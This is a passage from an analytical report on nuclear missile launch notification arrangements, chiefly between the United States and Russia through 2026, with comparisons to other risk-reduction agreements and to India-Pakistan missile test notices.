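Thirty minutes' notice would have broken the 1988 agreement, which requires 24 hours, if the agreement had applied. Peskov argued that it did not, because the Oreshnik was an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one (TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*). The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, also called it an intermediate-range missile, so the two governments agreed on its class. A missile's class depends on how far it can fly, not how far it flies in a particular launch, so an ICBM fired over the same short distance would have required 24 hours' notice.

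Two days later Peskov went further, saying in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says* that no document obliged Russia to give advance warning of an Oreshnik launch. He is probably right as a matter of law, though two documents come close to requiring it. The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement applies only to missiles flying towards the other party, and this one was flying towards Ukraine. The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles asks its subscribers, including Russia, to give notice of their launches, and it does not exempt intermediate-range missiles. But the code is not legally binding, and Russia suspended its notices under it in 2008.

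It is less clear how the message came about. Peskov first said that Russia's risk reduction center "operates automatically" and had sent an automated warning, and then that the warning was "simply a responsible move". But an automatic message does not reflect a decision that day to act responsibly. Somebody must also have told the center about the launch, since no sensor can detect a missile half an hour before it leaves the ground. Both remarks would make sense if Russia had a standing procedure to send a notice for any large ballistic missile, which the center followed without a new political decision each time. Peskov hinted at this when he said that the warning went out because the Oreshnik is ballistic, but he never described such a procedure.

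The timing suggests that Russia weighed the risk of warning Ukraine against the risk of alarming the United States. The United States was helping Ukraine defend itself, so a notice sent a day ahead could have reached Kyiv in time for people to prepare. A notice sent half an hour ahead gave away much less, but still told American warning crews what the plume was before they saw it. Such short notice could work only because the centers have permanent staff and a direct link. Norway sent its 1994 letter a month ahead, but it apparently never reached the Russian radar crews.

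American officials had reasons other than the notice to stay calm. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro* reports that the United States had already told Ukraine and its allies that Russia might test an experimental missile of this kind. Singh said that the United States had not changed its nuclear posture, but outsiders can't tell how much the notice contributed to that. Neither government has published the notice, so outsiders also don't know whether it named a launch area and an impact area, as a notice under the 1988 agreement must.

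Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, later called the warning "a stabilizing factor in the very dangerous situation" and said that Russia was committed to the practice and hoped the United States would be too (Nukta's *Russia warns US against spiral of escalation*). He had an interest in describing it that way, because Russia had just used a new missile in a war to send a message to the West, and talking about the warning let Moscow look careful while drawing more attention to the missile. Even so, Russia gave notice of a launch during a war, to a government that was arming its enemy, when it believed it had no duty to do so. That is better evidence that Russia sees a benefit in such notices than promises would be.

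### Missiles that the agreement leaves out

The Oreshnik is one of a growing number of missiles whose launches the 1988 agreement does not cover. Putin said after the strike that Russia was developing intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in response to American plans to produce and deploy similar ones in Europe and Asia. Each new type that either country builds adds launches that a warning crew may have to interpret. For these launches, an American crew depends on Russia choosing to send a notice early enough.

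The agreement also does not require Russia to announce tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile it is developing, however far the missile flies. A cruise missile flies under power through the atmosphere, more like an aircraft than a ballistic missile, so American crews would be less likely to mistake a test for an ICBM attack, but they would also have no agreed warning of it.

Space rockets are a borderline case. The 1991 START treaty required notice when a country used an ICBM or SLBM to carry something into space or the upper atmosphere, but that rule lapsed in 2009. Alberque and colleagues write that Russia and the United States still notify each other of both space and missile launches.

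### The treaty's expiry in February 2026

On the day New START expired, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) quoted Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urging both countries to keep sending launch notices. He described the notices as a New START procedure, as if they would end with the treaty unless the two countries chose to continue them.

New START's expiry on 5 February changed very little for launch notices, because Russia had stopped sending notices under the treaty three years earlier and the 1988 agreement has no end date. Washington had maintained that Russia was still bound by the whole treaty, including its launch notification clause. The expiry ended that dispute and left the 1988 agreement as the only one in force between the two countries that required notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch.

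The limits on warheads and missiles were less secure because no other agreement required them. Foreign Minister Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe them as long as it saw the United States doing the same, according to WTOP News' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Axios had reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal deal to keep the limits for at least six months, but Peskov called it "hard to imagine any informal extension". Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, was asked about such a deal on 17 February and replied, "I know of no such agreement", as Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Russia had promised three years earlier to keep both the limits and the launch notices, but by the spring of 2026 only the notices were still a legal duty, and the limits depended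 on each government's view of what the other was doing.

Ryabkov said on 5 March, a month after New START expired, that the 1988 agreement on launch notifications was working (RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026)). In June the foreign ministry said that the US-Russian hotlines still worked and that both sides still observed several formal arrangements on strategic stability, according to Moskva 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026). The two militaries had agreed on 5 February to restore a high-level dialogue suspended since 2021.

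Arms control talks did not follow. In October Ryabkov said that there was no dialogue on the subject beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events (RIA Novosti, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026). Unlike the exchange of telemetry under New START, the notices do not depend on such talks, because an officer at a risk reduction center can send one without any prior negotiation.

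### The launches of 2026

On 12 May 2026 Russia tested the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM that Putin said could fly more than 35,000 kilometers. Asked whether Moscow had told other countries about the launch, Kremlin spokesman Peskov answered "of course" and said Russia had sent the necessary notices to the United States and others. Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026) and the German outlet TAG24's *Russia tests long-range missile as expiration of US nuclear treaty lifts restrictions* both took this from TASS. Several news organizations carried the claim, but Peskov is its only source.

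Peskov repeated the claim the next day in broader terms, saying that Russia carries out "all such launches" with notification and in strict compliance with international practice (Teslova, 2026, *Kremlin hails Sarmat missile test as 'important event' for Russian security*). He also said that Moscow had heard no official American reaction to the test. If Russia had fired its largest missile without warning three months after New START expired, the United States would have had an obvious reason to complain and a receptive audience. Its apparent silence makes Peskov's claim more believable but does not confirm it.

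Peskov made the claim about Sarmat because a reporter asked, but nobody appears to have asked about the mobile ICBM that Russia launched on 28 August. That missile flew from Plesetsk in northwestern Russia to the Kura test site in Kamchatka, more than 6,700 kilometers to the east, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (2026). The defense ministry published a video and said that the test had confirmed the missile's technical characteristics, but did not name the missile. The report does not mention a notice. This is very weak evidence that Russia didn't give one, because many reports on routine tests don't mention notices and the notices themselves are secret.

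The 1988 agreement required Russia to give notice of the August launch even though the missile took off and landed in Russia. Such a notice can carry some risk in wartime. Russia had to tell the United States, Ukraine's most powerful supporter, at least a day ahead when and from where it planned to launch the missile. Less than a week earlier, according to unverified reports, Ukrainian drones had targeted Plesetsk.

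Russia may have tested the Sarmat again in the autumn. *росія могла таємно випробувати ядерну ракету "Сармат"* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes suspicious activity in satellite images but says they contain no direct proof of a launch. The agency calls the possible test secret, but American satellites would have detected any launch, and the US government would know whether Russia gave notice first. Further tests are likely. *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, sees signs in satellite images that Russia is preparing to deploy the missile despite years of delays and failed tests.

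### Russia's statement of August 2026 and the Shenzhen meeting

The foreign ministry made its clearest recent statement about launch notifications in August 2026, when it rejected an American appeal, joined by 40 other countries, for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. It called the appeal legally unfounded and muddled, and said that Russia did not consider itself one of the countries addressed because it already gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis (RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026)).

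RT is a Russian state outlet and the ministry gave its comments to TASS, so the statement reached the public entirely through state media. It is still useful evidence. The ministry was attacking American conduct on this subject and could have said so if Washington had stopped sending its own notices, but it described the exchange as reciprocal. It was also responding to an American appeal, when Washington could easily have embarrassed Russia by contradicting the claim.

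The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, records that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notification. It also reports that the United States has proposed launch notifications among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but that the State Department said in May these proposals "have not yet gained consensus".

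On the day of that update, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. Their joint statement said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable for it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) lists the statement's other subjects, which included UN reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court. Launch notifications are not among the points that Anews or the Congressional Research Service reports. The dialogue could well cover them, since the United States has already proposed them to both countries, but no commitment to discuss them has been reported.

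### What American silence is worth as evidence

The US government can best judge whether Russia has kept its promise, because it can detect Russian launches and knows which notices it received. The law requires the State Department to report every year on how well countries keep their arms control commitments. The April 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers 2024 and says that the United States was still notifying Russia of its ICBM and SLBM launches, and of its heavy bomber exercises under the 1989 agreement. This passage is in the part on American compliance and does not say whether Russia was doing the same.

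The report's part on other countries' nuclear commitments has no chapter on the 1988 agreement, though chapters elsewhere cover Russia's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. If the department had found that Russia missed launch notices, it would probably have listed them alongside these other failures. The report covers the year of the Dnipro strike, so the lack of a chapter also suggests that Washington did not regard the late Oreshnik notice as a breach of the 1988 agreement.

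Russia could have missed a notice without the public report mentioning it. The department says it puts some findings only in secret annexes and tries to settle concerns through diplomacy where it can. One missed or late notice, followed by a private explanation from Moscow, might never become public. A long series of such lapses would be harder to keep quiet, because several departments and intelligence agencies contribute to the report and congressional committees oversee the work. American silence is therefore better evidence that Russia has not abandoned the notices than that it has sent every one.

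The 2025 report is also better evidence for 2024 than for the period since New START expired. Alberque and colleagues suggested that if the next edition, due in April 2026, still mentioned the 1988 agreement, that would be a sign that the notices had continued. It is unclear whether the department has published that edition. The 2025 report covered events under President Biden. President Trump has been seeking a new arms agreement with both Russia and China, so his administration may be slower to complain about a missed notice.

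Singh confirmed the Oreshnik notice on the day of the strike, so confidentiality alone does not explain why American officials say so little. They could presumably have confirmed the Sarmat notice too, or denied receiving one.

The United States has kept sending its own launch notices, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem that Russia has done the same. Washington eventually stopped sending the other New START notifications after Moscow did, so it might be expected to respond the same way if Russia stopped sending launch notices. But a launch notice protects the country that sends it even if the other side sends nothing back, so the United States would have reason to continue either way.

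Outsiders have one other source, the public warnings that governments issue to aircraft and ships before dangerous activity. International conventions on civil aviation and safety at sea require these warnings. If Russia closed an area under a missile's path on the day of a launch, that would show that it planned the launch and was willing to let others see that something was coming. It would not show that Russia also notified Washington. If no warning preceded a long-range launch, that would be a reason to ask whether Russia had notified Washington.

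## Other US-Russian arrangements that failed or lasted

The 1988 agreement is one of several arrangements the United States and Russia have made to keep accidents and misreadings from turning into a war. Because the two governments are the same in each case, comparing the arrangements helps show what makes one last. Two agreements from 2000 would have gone much further than the 1988 agreement, but neither took effect. In 2008 Russia stopped sending launch notices under a multilateral code, though it kept sending them to Washington. Two older agreements, on incidents at sea and on bomber exercises, have lasted. A communication line for air safety over Syria also lasted, though Russia cut it off in 2017 and soon restored it.

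### The Joint Data Exchange Center

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in principle to share what their countries' satellites and radars detected, as well as their launch plans. On 4 June 2000, the two countries signed an agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the full text.

American and Russian officers would have worked there together around the clock. When either country's early-warning system detected a launch, its officers would have told their counterparts the time, the general class of missile, the launch area and the direction of flight. For a ballistic missile, they would also have given the expected place and time of impact. They would not have said which satellite or radar the data came from, so neither country would have had to reveal how well a particular sensor worked.

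The exchange was to grow in three phases:

- Phase I covered ICBMs, SLBMs and, with rare exceptions, space rockets belonging to either country.
- Phase II added the two countries' other ballistic missiles if they had a range of more than 1,500 kilometers or climbed above 500 kilometers.
- Phase III added other countries' missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometers, if they were heading over or towards American or Russian territory. It also added some foreign space rockets and any foreign launch that might confuse the other side's warning system.

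The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 would have come under Phase III. The agreement defined a ballistic missile by its path, not its payload, so a rocket carrying scientific instruments counted as one. If the center had been open, a Russian duty officer could have asked the Americans in the same room what their satellites had detected, and they might have confirmed a single launch from Andøya. The center would have been less useful if Russia suspected that the missile was American, because Russia could hardly rely on American data to rule out an American attack.

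The United States had good reason to share its data anyway. According to *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010), the project was originally meant to support Russia's weak early-warning system, and the United States would have been the target of any Russian launch ordered on a false alarm. The project therefore can't have failed because sharing data didn't benefit the sender.

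But it required much more than sending a message. The plan called for a building on about a hectare of land in Moscow, with 16 American and 81 Russian staff. Each country would supply twelve officers for the duty crews. Fifty of the Russians would have been security personnel, and ten more would have cooked, cleaned and kept the grounds. The two governments were to split the costs equally if their legislatures provided the money.

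### Why the center never opened

The two governments meant to open the center within a year of signing, but they left some of the hardest practical questions for later. Under Article 9, they would agree on taxes and customs duties once they had settled the center's design. Article 15 barred construction until separate agreements on liability (who would pay for any damage) were in force. Either government could therefore stop the project by leaving one of these questions unsettled, without withdrawing from it.

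The United States and Russia argued about tax and liability for years. Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reports that they reached an agreement in 2005, which American officials saw as a basis for ending the holdup. In early 2008, the two governments were still working out the legal details. By then the Russian government had released the site for another purpose and proposed two alternatives.

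Missile defense was the larger political dispute. Alberque and colleagues write that talks stalled in 2001, when the new George W. Bush administration put missile defense ahead of joint risk reduction. In April 2007 Russian officials told Arms Control Today that Russia would not go ahead with the center while the United States was trying to base anti-missile systems in Poland and the Czech Republic. American officials said Russia had never told them of this condition. Tax and liability issues had already held up the project for several years by then, but missile defense gave Moscow a reason not to resolve them.

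Neither government rejected the idea outright. In April 2008 Bush told Putin he was worried that missile tests could cause a misunderstanding and lead to nuclear war. Both men were optimistic about finding a solution, but Alberque and colleagues found no evidence that they did. Unless the two governments had extended it, the agreement expired on 4 June 2010, after ten years. Twenty days later Presidents Obama and Medvedev said in a joint statement that they were still working on a mechanism for exchanging early-warning data. Collina notes that officials had come to see the project as a way to cooperate on missile defense, the subject that had helped to block it. The two governments gave up after Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles.

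The center might not have lasted even if it had opened. NATO and Russia ran a similar project, the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, which shared air traffic information so that both could respond to a hijacked airliner. Sites in Norway, Turkey and Russia sent data to coordination centers in Warsaw and Moscow. NATO and Russia declared the system ready for initial use after an exercise in June 2011, practiced with it again in 2012 and 2013, and abandoned it in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

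### The Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System

The second agreement of 2000 was much closer to the 1988 one. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed it in Brussels on 16 December, and it would have created a Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System. A Pentagon official said the 1995 rocket alarm was one of the main reasons for negotiating it (Bleek 2001, *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*).

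As in the 1988 agreement, a state had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, and the notice covered four days. The new agreement also set a maximum of 30 days' notice. A state could extend the four days with one hour's warning, and one notice could cover several launches. Within 48 hours of a launch, the state had to send a second message reporting that it had taken place, so the other side would know to stop expecting it.

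The new system also covered many more launches. An American official told Bleek that it applied to any ballistic missile with a range *or* a maximum altitude above 500 kilometers. Alberque and colleagues write that the missile had to exceed 500 kilometers in range *and* altitude. A missile on an efficient path climbs to only about a quarter of the distance it travels, so it would have had to fly roughly 2,000 kilometers to be covered under their version, while Bleek's would have covered one that flew 600. Bleek's version is more likely, because his source was involved in the negotiations and because the data center agreement, signed six months earlier, also used "or".

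The agreement would have covered tests of an intermediate-range missile like the Oreshnik, which the 1988 agreement leaves out. But states could exempt combat launches, so it need not have covered the strike on Dnipro. The American official said that for space launches the agreement "establishes a norm but allows exceptions", for instance for national security. Notices about satellites leaving orbit and about experiments that might disturb warning radars were voluntary.

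These notices would have required little more than the ones Washington and Moscow were already exchanging, but the two governments never began to send them because they had tied the system to the data center. The Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000) reproduces a Russian Foreign Ministry factsheet that says the system was to be based there, and Bleek reports that the deadline for starting it was timed to match the center's opening. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could presumably have carried the notices without a new building. But the dispute over the building dragged on and delayed the notices too, and Russia eventually refused to start them while the United States continued its missile defense work with NATO.

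Later accounts can give the impression that the system is in use. Brockmann's *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* lists the December 2000 agreement as an addition to the 1988 one and says that all four of the world's launch notification agreements were operating in 2023. Of those two agreements, only the 1988 one was operating.

### The Hague Code and Russia's stop in 2008

The Hague Code of Conduct grew out of talks among states that coordinate their controls on missile exports. It took effect in November 2002 with 93 subscribers and now has 145. Subscribing states make a political commitment, not a legal one, to file a yearly declaration about their missile and space programs and to give notice of their ballistic missile and space launches. A notice should include the general class of the missile or rocket, the period in which the launch may take place, the launch area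 and the planned direction. States upload their notices to a restricted website, run by Austria, that all subscribers can read.

The Code sets no deadline for a notice, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), and it does not firmly define which launches count. Some subscribers do not report launches of missiles with a range below 500 kilometers, and practice on research rockets also varies, according to an earlier brief from the Consortium (2023). Maitre's *The HCoC and the Use of Ballistic Missiles in Conflict* (2024) explains that the notices cover tests but not wartime strikes. Nobody checks the notices, and there is no penalty for failing to send one.

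In 1999 Russia proposed a Global Control System, partly as an alternative to American missile defense. It would have given its members security guarantees and included an international center to monitor launches. The other states chose the simpler Code, but Russia still subscribed to it and began sending notices in 2004.

The United States delayed its notices to the Code. When it signed up in 2002, it said that it would start sending them once the Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System was working. That system depended on the data center, which in turn depended on an agreement about tax and liability. The Dutch government thought the delay unnecessary. According to the U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *Netherlands/HCOC* (2008), a diplomatic cable that later leaked, a Dutch official pointed out that for safety reasons the United States often gave the same information to the international shipping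 and aviation organizations, where it became public. She asked why the United States could not also send this information to the Code's subscribers.

On 1 January 2008 Russia stopped sending its notices too. It made no public announcement, but several foreign officials confirmed the decision to Arms Control Today and relayed Russia's two reasons. Russia had proposed making the notices and yearly reports more optional, to make it easier for other states to join the Code, and the other members had refused. Russia also complained that some members were not sending notices. The officials did not name the United States, but it was the obvious target because it had never sent a notice through the Code.

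The decision counts against the view that states keep sending launch notices because doing so takes little work. A Code notice took about as much work as one under the 1988 agreement. It went to over a hundred more governments but could be less precise, because it needed only a direction, not the coordinates of an impact area. Russia stopped sending Code notices in peacetime, over a much smaller complaint than the ones it had in 2023.

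Russia may have given up less than it seemed to when it stopped sending notices in 2008. The Dutch official said that it had complied only "half-heartedly", with notices of some commercial space launches. If she was right, Russia had never used the Code to announce its missile tests. She was in a position to know, because the Netherlands could read the notices. However, press accounts describe the Russian notices as covering missile launches as well, and the cable reporting her remarks is an American diplomat's summary of one conversation.

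When Russia stopped sending notices under the Code in January 2008, it kept notifying the United States of its ICBM and SLBM launches under both the 1988 agreement and START. Of the Code's 128 members, only Russia, the United States, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, so most of the governments that lost their notices could not have started a nuclear war by misreading a Russian test. The Code notices therefore gave Russia little extra protection. Russia stood to gain mainly from the other members' notices, and the United States, whose notices it would most have wanted, was sending none.

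The Russian government thus kept one set of notices while dropping another that took almost as little effort to send, though its grievances were the same in both cases. Weeks earlier it had also stopped its inspections, data exchanges and notifications under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. But the notices it kept were legally binding and the Code's were not, so we can't tell from this episode whether the law or who received the warning influenced Russia more.

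### What happened to the Code's notices after 2010

The United States tried to restart the exchange in May 2010, a month after signing New START. In a confidential note of 7 May, it promised notices of its commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of its ICBM and SLBM launches, but did not say which tests it would leave out. *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*, an Associated Press report in The Moscow Times, quotes a senior diplomat as saying that Moscow was now expected to resume the exchange. The American notices began that June, according to Alberque and colleagues.

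No public source confirms that Russia followed. The year-by-year record in NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)* does not mention a Russian return, though it reports that the 2012 meeting noted recent developments in launch notifications, which might refer to one. In August 2026 the EU consortium wrote in passing that the United States and Russia had been carrying out the 1988 agreement "alongside their HCoC obligations". This suggests that Russia has resumed, but the consortium promotes the Code and gave no details. Alberque and colleagues think neither country's compliance can be judged from public sources.

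Other subscribers can see whether Russian notices appear on the Austrian website, but the notices are confidential and no subscriber has said whether they do. Russia has not left the Code and was still attending the yearly meetings in 2023, although Brockmann reports that it was believed to have blocked the chair from publishing a summary.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies have followed since 1972, deals with a danger that arises every time their ships meet. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a large ocean-going fleet, whose ships began to disrupt American exercises, push against other vessels and shine lights at their bridges to blind the crews. American ships behaved badly too. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS Essex. Formal talks began in October 1971, and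 the two sides signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

The agreement mostly sets rules about what ships and aircraft must not do to each other, and it lists signals for dangerous situations. Under the agreement, each side also publishes a warning to ships and aircraft three to five days before dangerous activity at sea, and each navy informs the other directly about hazardous incidents.

Governments would normally rather not report accidents, but reporting one at sea reveals very little to the other side. If an American destroyer and a Russian frigate scrape hulls, both crews know at once, so neither navy can hide the collision from the other. The report lets the two navies discuss what happened before either government draws its own conclusions.

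The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side withdraws, and it has outlasted the Soviet Union, which signed it. The two navies are supposed to meet every year to review it. Alberque and colleagues write that the navies have missed only three meetings, in 1994, 2004 and 2014. The agreement survived the missed meeting in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, and by their account the navies have kept meeting since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

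Alberque and colleagues suggest that the agreement may have lasted because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, away from politics. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two defense departments were also in charge of the failed data center. The agreement's survival also doesn't show that crews always obey it. A complaint from one navy about a particular ship or aircraft would be public evidence that they don't.

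### Notice of strategic exercises

The Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises, like the 1988 agreement, began as part of the START negotiations. The two governments signed it separately from START, in Wyoming on 23 September 1989. It requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers.

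An exercise can look like preparation for an attack, because bombers taking off in large numbers for training look much like bombers leaving their bases before a war. With the notice, the other side knows when to expect the exercise. The sender reveals the timing of an event that satellites would probably detect anyway, and can still hold other exercises without announcing them.

This agreement remained legally binding after the suspension of New START in 2023 and the treaty's expiry in 2026. There is less evidence that both countries still send the notices. Alberque and colleagues quote the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 as saying that the agreement remains in force, and they write that the two countries have used it regularly and clearly value it. But outsiders would find it harder to recognize an unannounced exercise as a violation than an unannounced missile launch,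 because each side has to announce only one exercise a year.

### The line over Syria

In October 2015, soon after Russia began bombing in support of the Syrian government, the American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on avoiding incidents in the air. Their aircraft were flying combat missions for different sides in the same small airspace, and the memorandum let officers warn each other about flights that might come too close together. Russia suspended it in June 2017, the day after an American fighter shot down a Syrian government aircraft.

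Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides resumed using the arrangement soon afterwards. Suspending it was an easy way for Moscow to show anger, but it removed a protection for Russian pilots as well as American ones. The longer the suspension lasted, the more likely it was that a Russian aircraft would be involved in a collision or shootdown. Restoring the arrangement required no new treaty, money or construction, because the officers and the procedure were already in place.

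The two countries set up a similar line between US European Command and the Russian defense ministry in early 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Relations were worse then than at any time during the long argument over the data center's taxes.

### What separates the two groups

The table compares the arrangements on three points that might explain their fate. Its entries on effort and danger are judgements.

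| Arrangement | Effort to send | Needed a joint center or further agreement | Danger between the two militaries if it stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Data Exchange Center | High | Yes | Moderate: Russia's own warning system was weak | Never opened |
| Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System | Low | Yes | Low: the 1988 agreement covered the longest-range missiles | Never took effect |
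| Cooperative Airspace Initiative | High | Yes | Low: it dealt mainly with hijacked airliners | Abandoned in 2014 |
| Hague Code notices | Low | No, but the United States waited for one | Low: Washington received most of the same warnings directly | Russia stopped in 2008; no confirmed return |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Low | No | High: collisions between warships or aircraft | In force since 1972 |
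| 1989 exercise agreement | Very low | No | Moderate: an exercise might look like preparation for war | In force |
| Syria line | Low | No | High: collisions or shootdowns | Suspended in June 2017, soon resumed |

Neither low effort nor legal force distinguishes the arrangements that lasted from those that failed. The Code notices and the notices planned in December 2000 also required little effort, and the two agreements of 2000 contained binding obligations but were never carried out.

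The arrangements that lasted could all run with existing staff and channels, and neither government had to settle another dispute first. The same was true of the Code for Russia, which had been sending notices through it for almost four years. But there was no danger that only the Code's notices could prevent. American warning crews still knew when to expect a Russian ICBM after Russia stopped sending them, whereas cutting the Syria line made Russia's own pilots less safe the same day.

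## India and Pakistan: missile test notices and lists of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan have fought each other while two notification agreements between them were in force. Under a 2005 agreement, each country tells the other before it tests a ballistic missile. Under the Non-Attack Agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and each gives the other a list of its sites every 1 January. They have continued to exchange these lists since they last fought, in May 2025. The test notices may have continued too, but there is much less public evidence of them.

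### The 2005 agreement on missile tests

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 they signed a memorandum in Lahore promising advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but neither side could rely on the promise. Dawn's *India flouts ballistic tests accord* reports a Pakistani complaint in March 2003 that India had tested a Prithvi missile without notice. India had given notice of an Agni test that January, and Pakistan had announced its own test the day before the complaint.

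India proposed a formal agreement in June 2004, and the two governments signed it in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. A junior minister told India's Parliament that year that the agreement's purpose included "predictability and transparency of intent". India's Ministry of External Affairs published the official text as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*.

A country must give notice at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. If India wants to test a missile between 10 and 14 June, it must notify Pakistan by 7 June and may then fire on any of the five days. The notice goes through the foreign ministries and the high commissions (embassies between Commonwealth countries). Both sides must keep it confidential unless they agree otherwise.

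The agreement also requires the launch site and the missile's entire flight path to be at least 40 kilometers from the international border and from the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir. The planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometers from both lines. These rules help a radar crew even if it never receives the notice, because a missile that comes within 40 kilometers of either line can't be a test that is going to plan.

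The notice contains very little information. The standard form has blanks for the first and last day of the launch window and a fixed sentence stating that the launch site, impact area and path comply with the distance rules. It has no blanks for the locations of the launch and impact areas, both of which the US-Soviet agreement of 1988 requires. The receiving country has to estimate these from the public warnings to aircraft and ships that the 2005 agreement also requires the testing country to issue.

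### Missing and late notices

The 2005 agreement covers surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea, but not cruise, air defense or anti-satellite missiles. India tested two air defense missiles on the day of the signing, Dawn reported, and did not have to announce the tests.

It is less clear whether the agreement covers submarine missiles. Alberque and colleagues say that it does only if the test takes place on land or from a surfaced submarine. The text uses only the phrase "sea launched", which could include launches from a submerged submarine. In interviews between 2022 and 2025, senior officials in both New Delhi and Islamabad complained to them that the other country had not announced tests it should have, including tests of submarine missiles. The two governments may therefore read the rule differently. Outsiders can't check the complaints because the notices are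 confidential and Alberque and colleagues don't list the launches.

India tested its long-range Agni-5 missile on 11 March 2024. Three days later, Pakistani spokesperson Mumtaz Zahra Baloch said that India had given notice of the test but had not met the three-day deadline, according to The Week's *Pakistan urges India to comply with stipulated timeline of flight testing* (2024). Only Pakistan made this claim, but it was criticizing India and had no reason to invent a notice, so its statement is good evidence that one arrived. Even when notice is late, the other side learns that a test is coming, though it has less time to alert its radar crews.

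Alberque and colleagues also point out that a country may launch several missiles in one window, so the receiving side could worry that an attack might begin under cover of an announced series of tests. The distance rules reduce this danger only once radars have tracked each missile long enough to show where it is going.

### The BrahMos accident of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by accident. It flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, but including them would have made no difference, because India could not have given three days' notice of an accidental launch.

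India could still have used a hotline to tell Pakistan what had happened. The two armies' directors of military operations have had one since the aftermath of the 1971 war, and in 2005 the two countries agreed on another between their foreign ministries to reduce nuclear risks. According to Alberque and colleagues, India used neither and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference. A 2007 agreement covers accidents, but its title limits it to those "related to nuclear weapons", so India could argue that it didn't apply to a stray conventional missile.

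A prompt call would have protected India more than any notice of a routine test. A missile from a nuclear-armed rival had just come down in Pakistan, and Pakistan might have fired back. The call would have taken a few minutes on an existing line. India did not make it promptly, which shows that governments do not always send a message even when it takes little effort and protects them.

The most likely obstacle was that sending the message meant admitting a mistake. Unlike with a test notice, officers first had to work out what had gone wrong and report it to their superiors, and someone senior had to agree to tell Pakistan that India had lost control of a missile.

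India publicly admitted the accident two days after the launch, but that is far too late for a message meant to prevent retaliation. Pakistan had already had to decide how to respond without an explanation. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India launched the missile deliberately, as a provocation or to test Pakistan's reactions.

### What goes into the yearly lists

The Non-Attack Agreement grew out of a fear of air raids. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor under construction in Iraq, and Pakistan worried that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that Pakistan's leading nuclear official, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would answer such a raid by striking nuclear facilities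 in Mumbai. In December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and officials spent the next three years turning the promise into a treaty.

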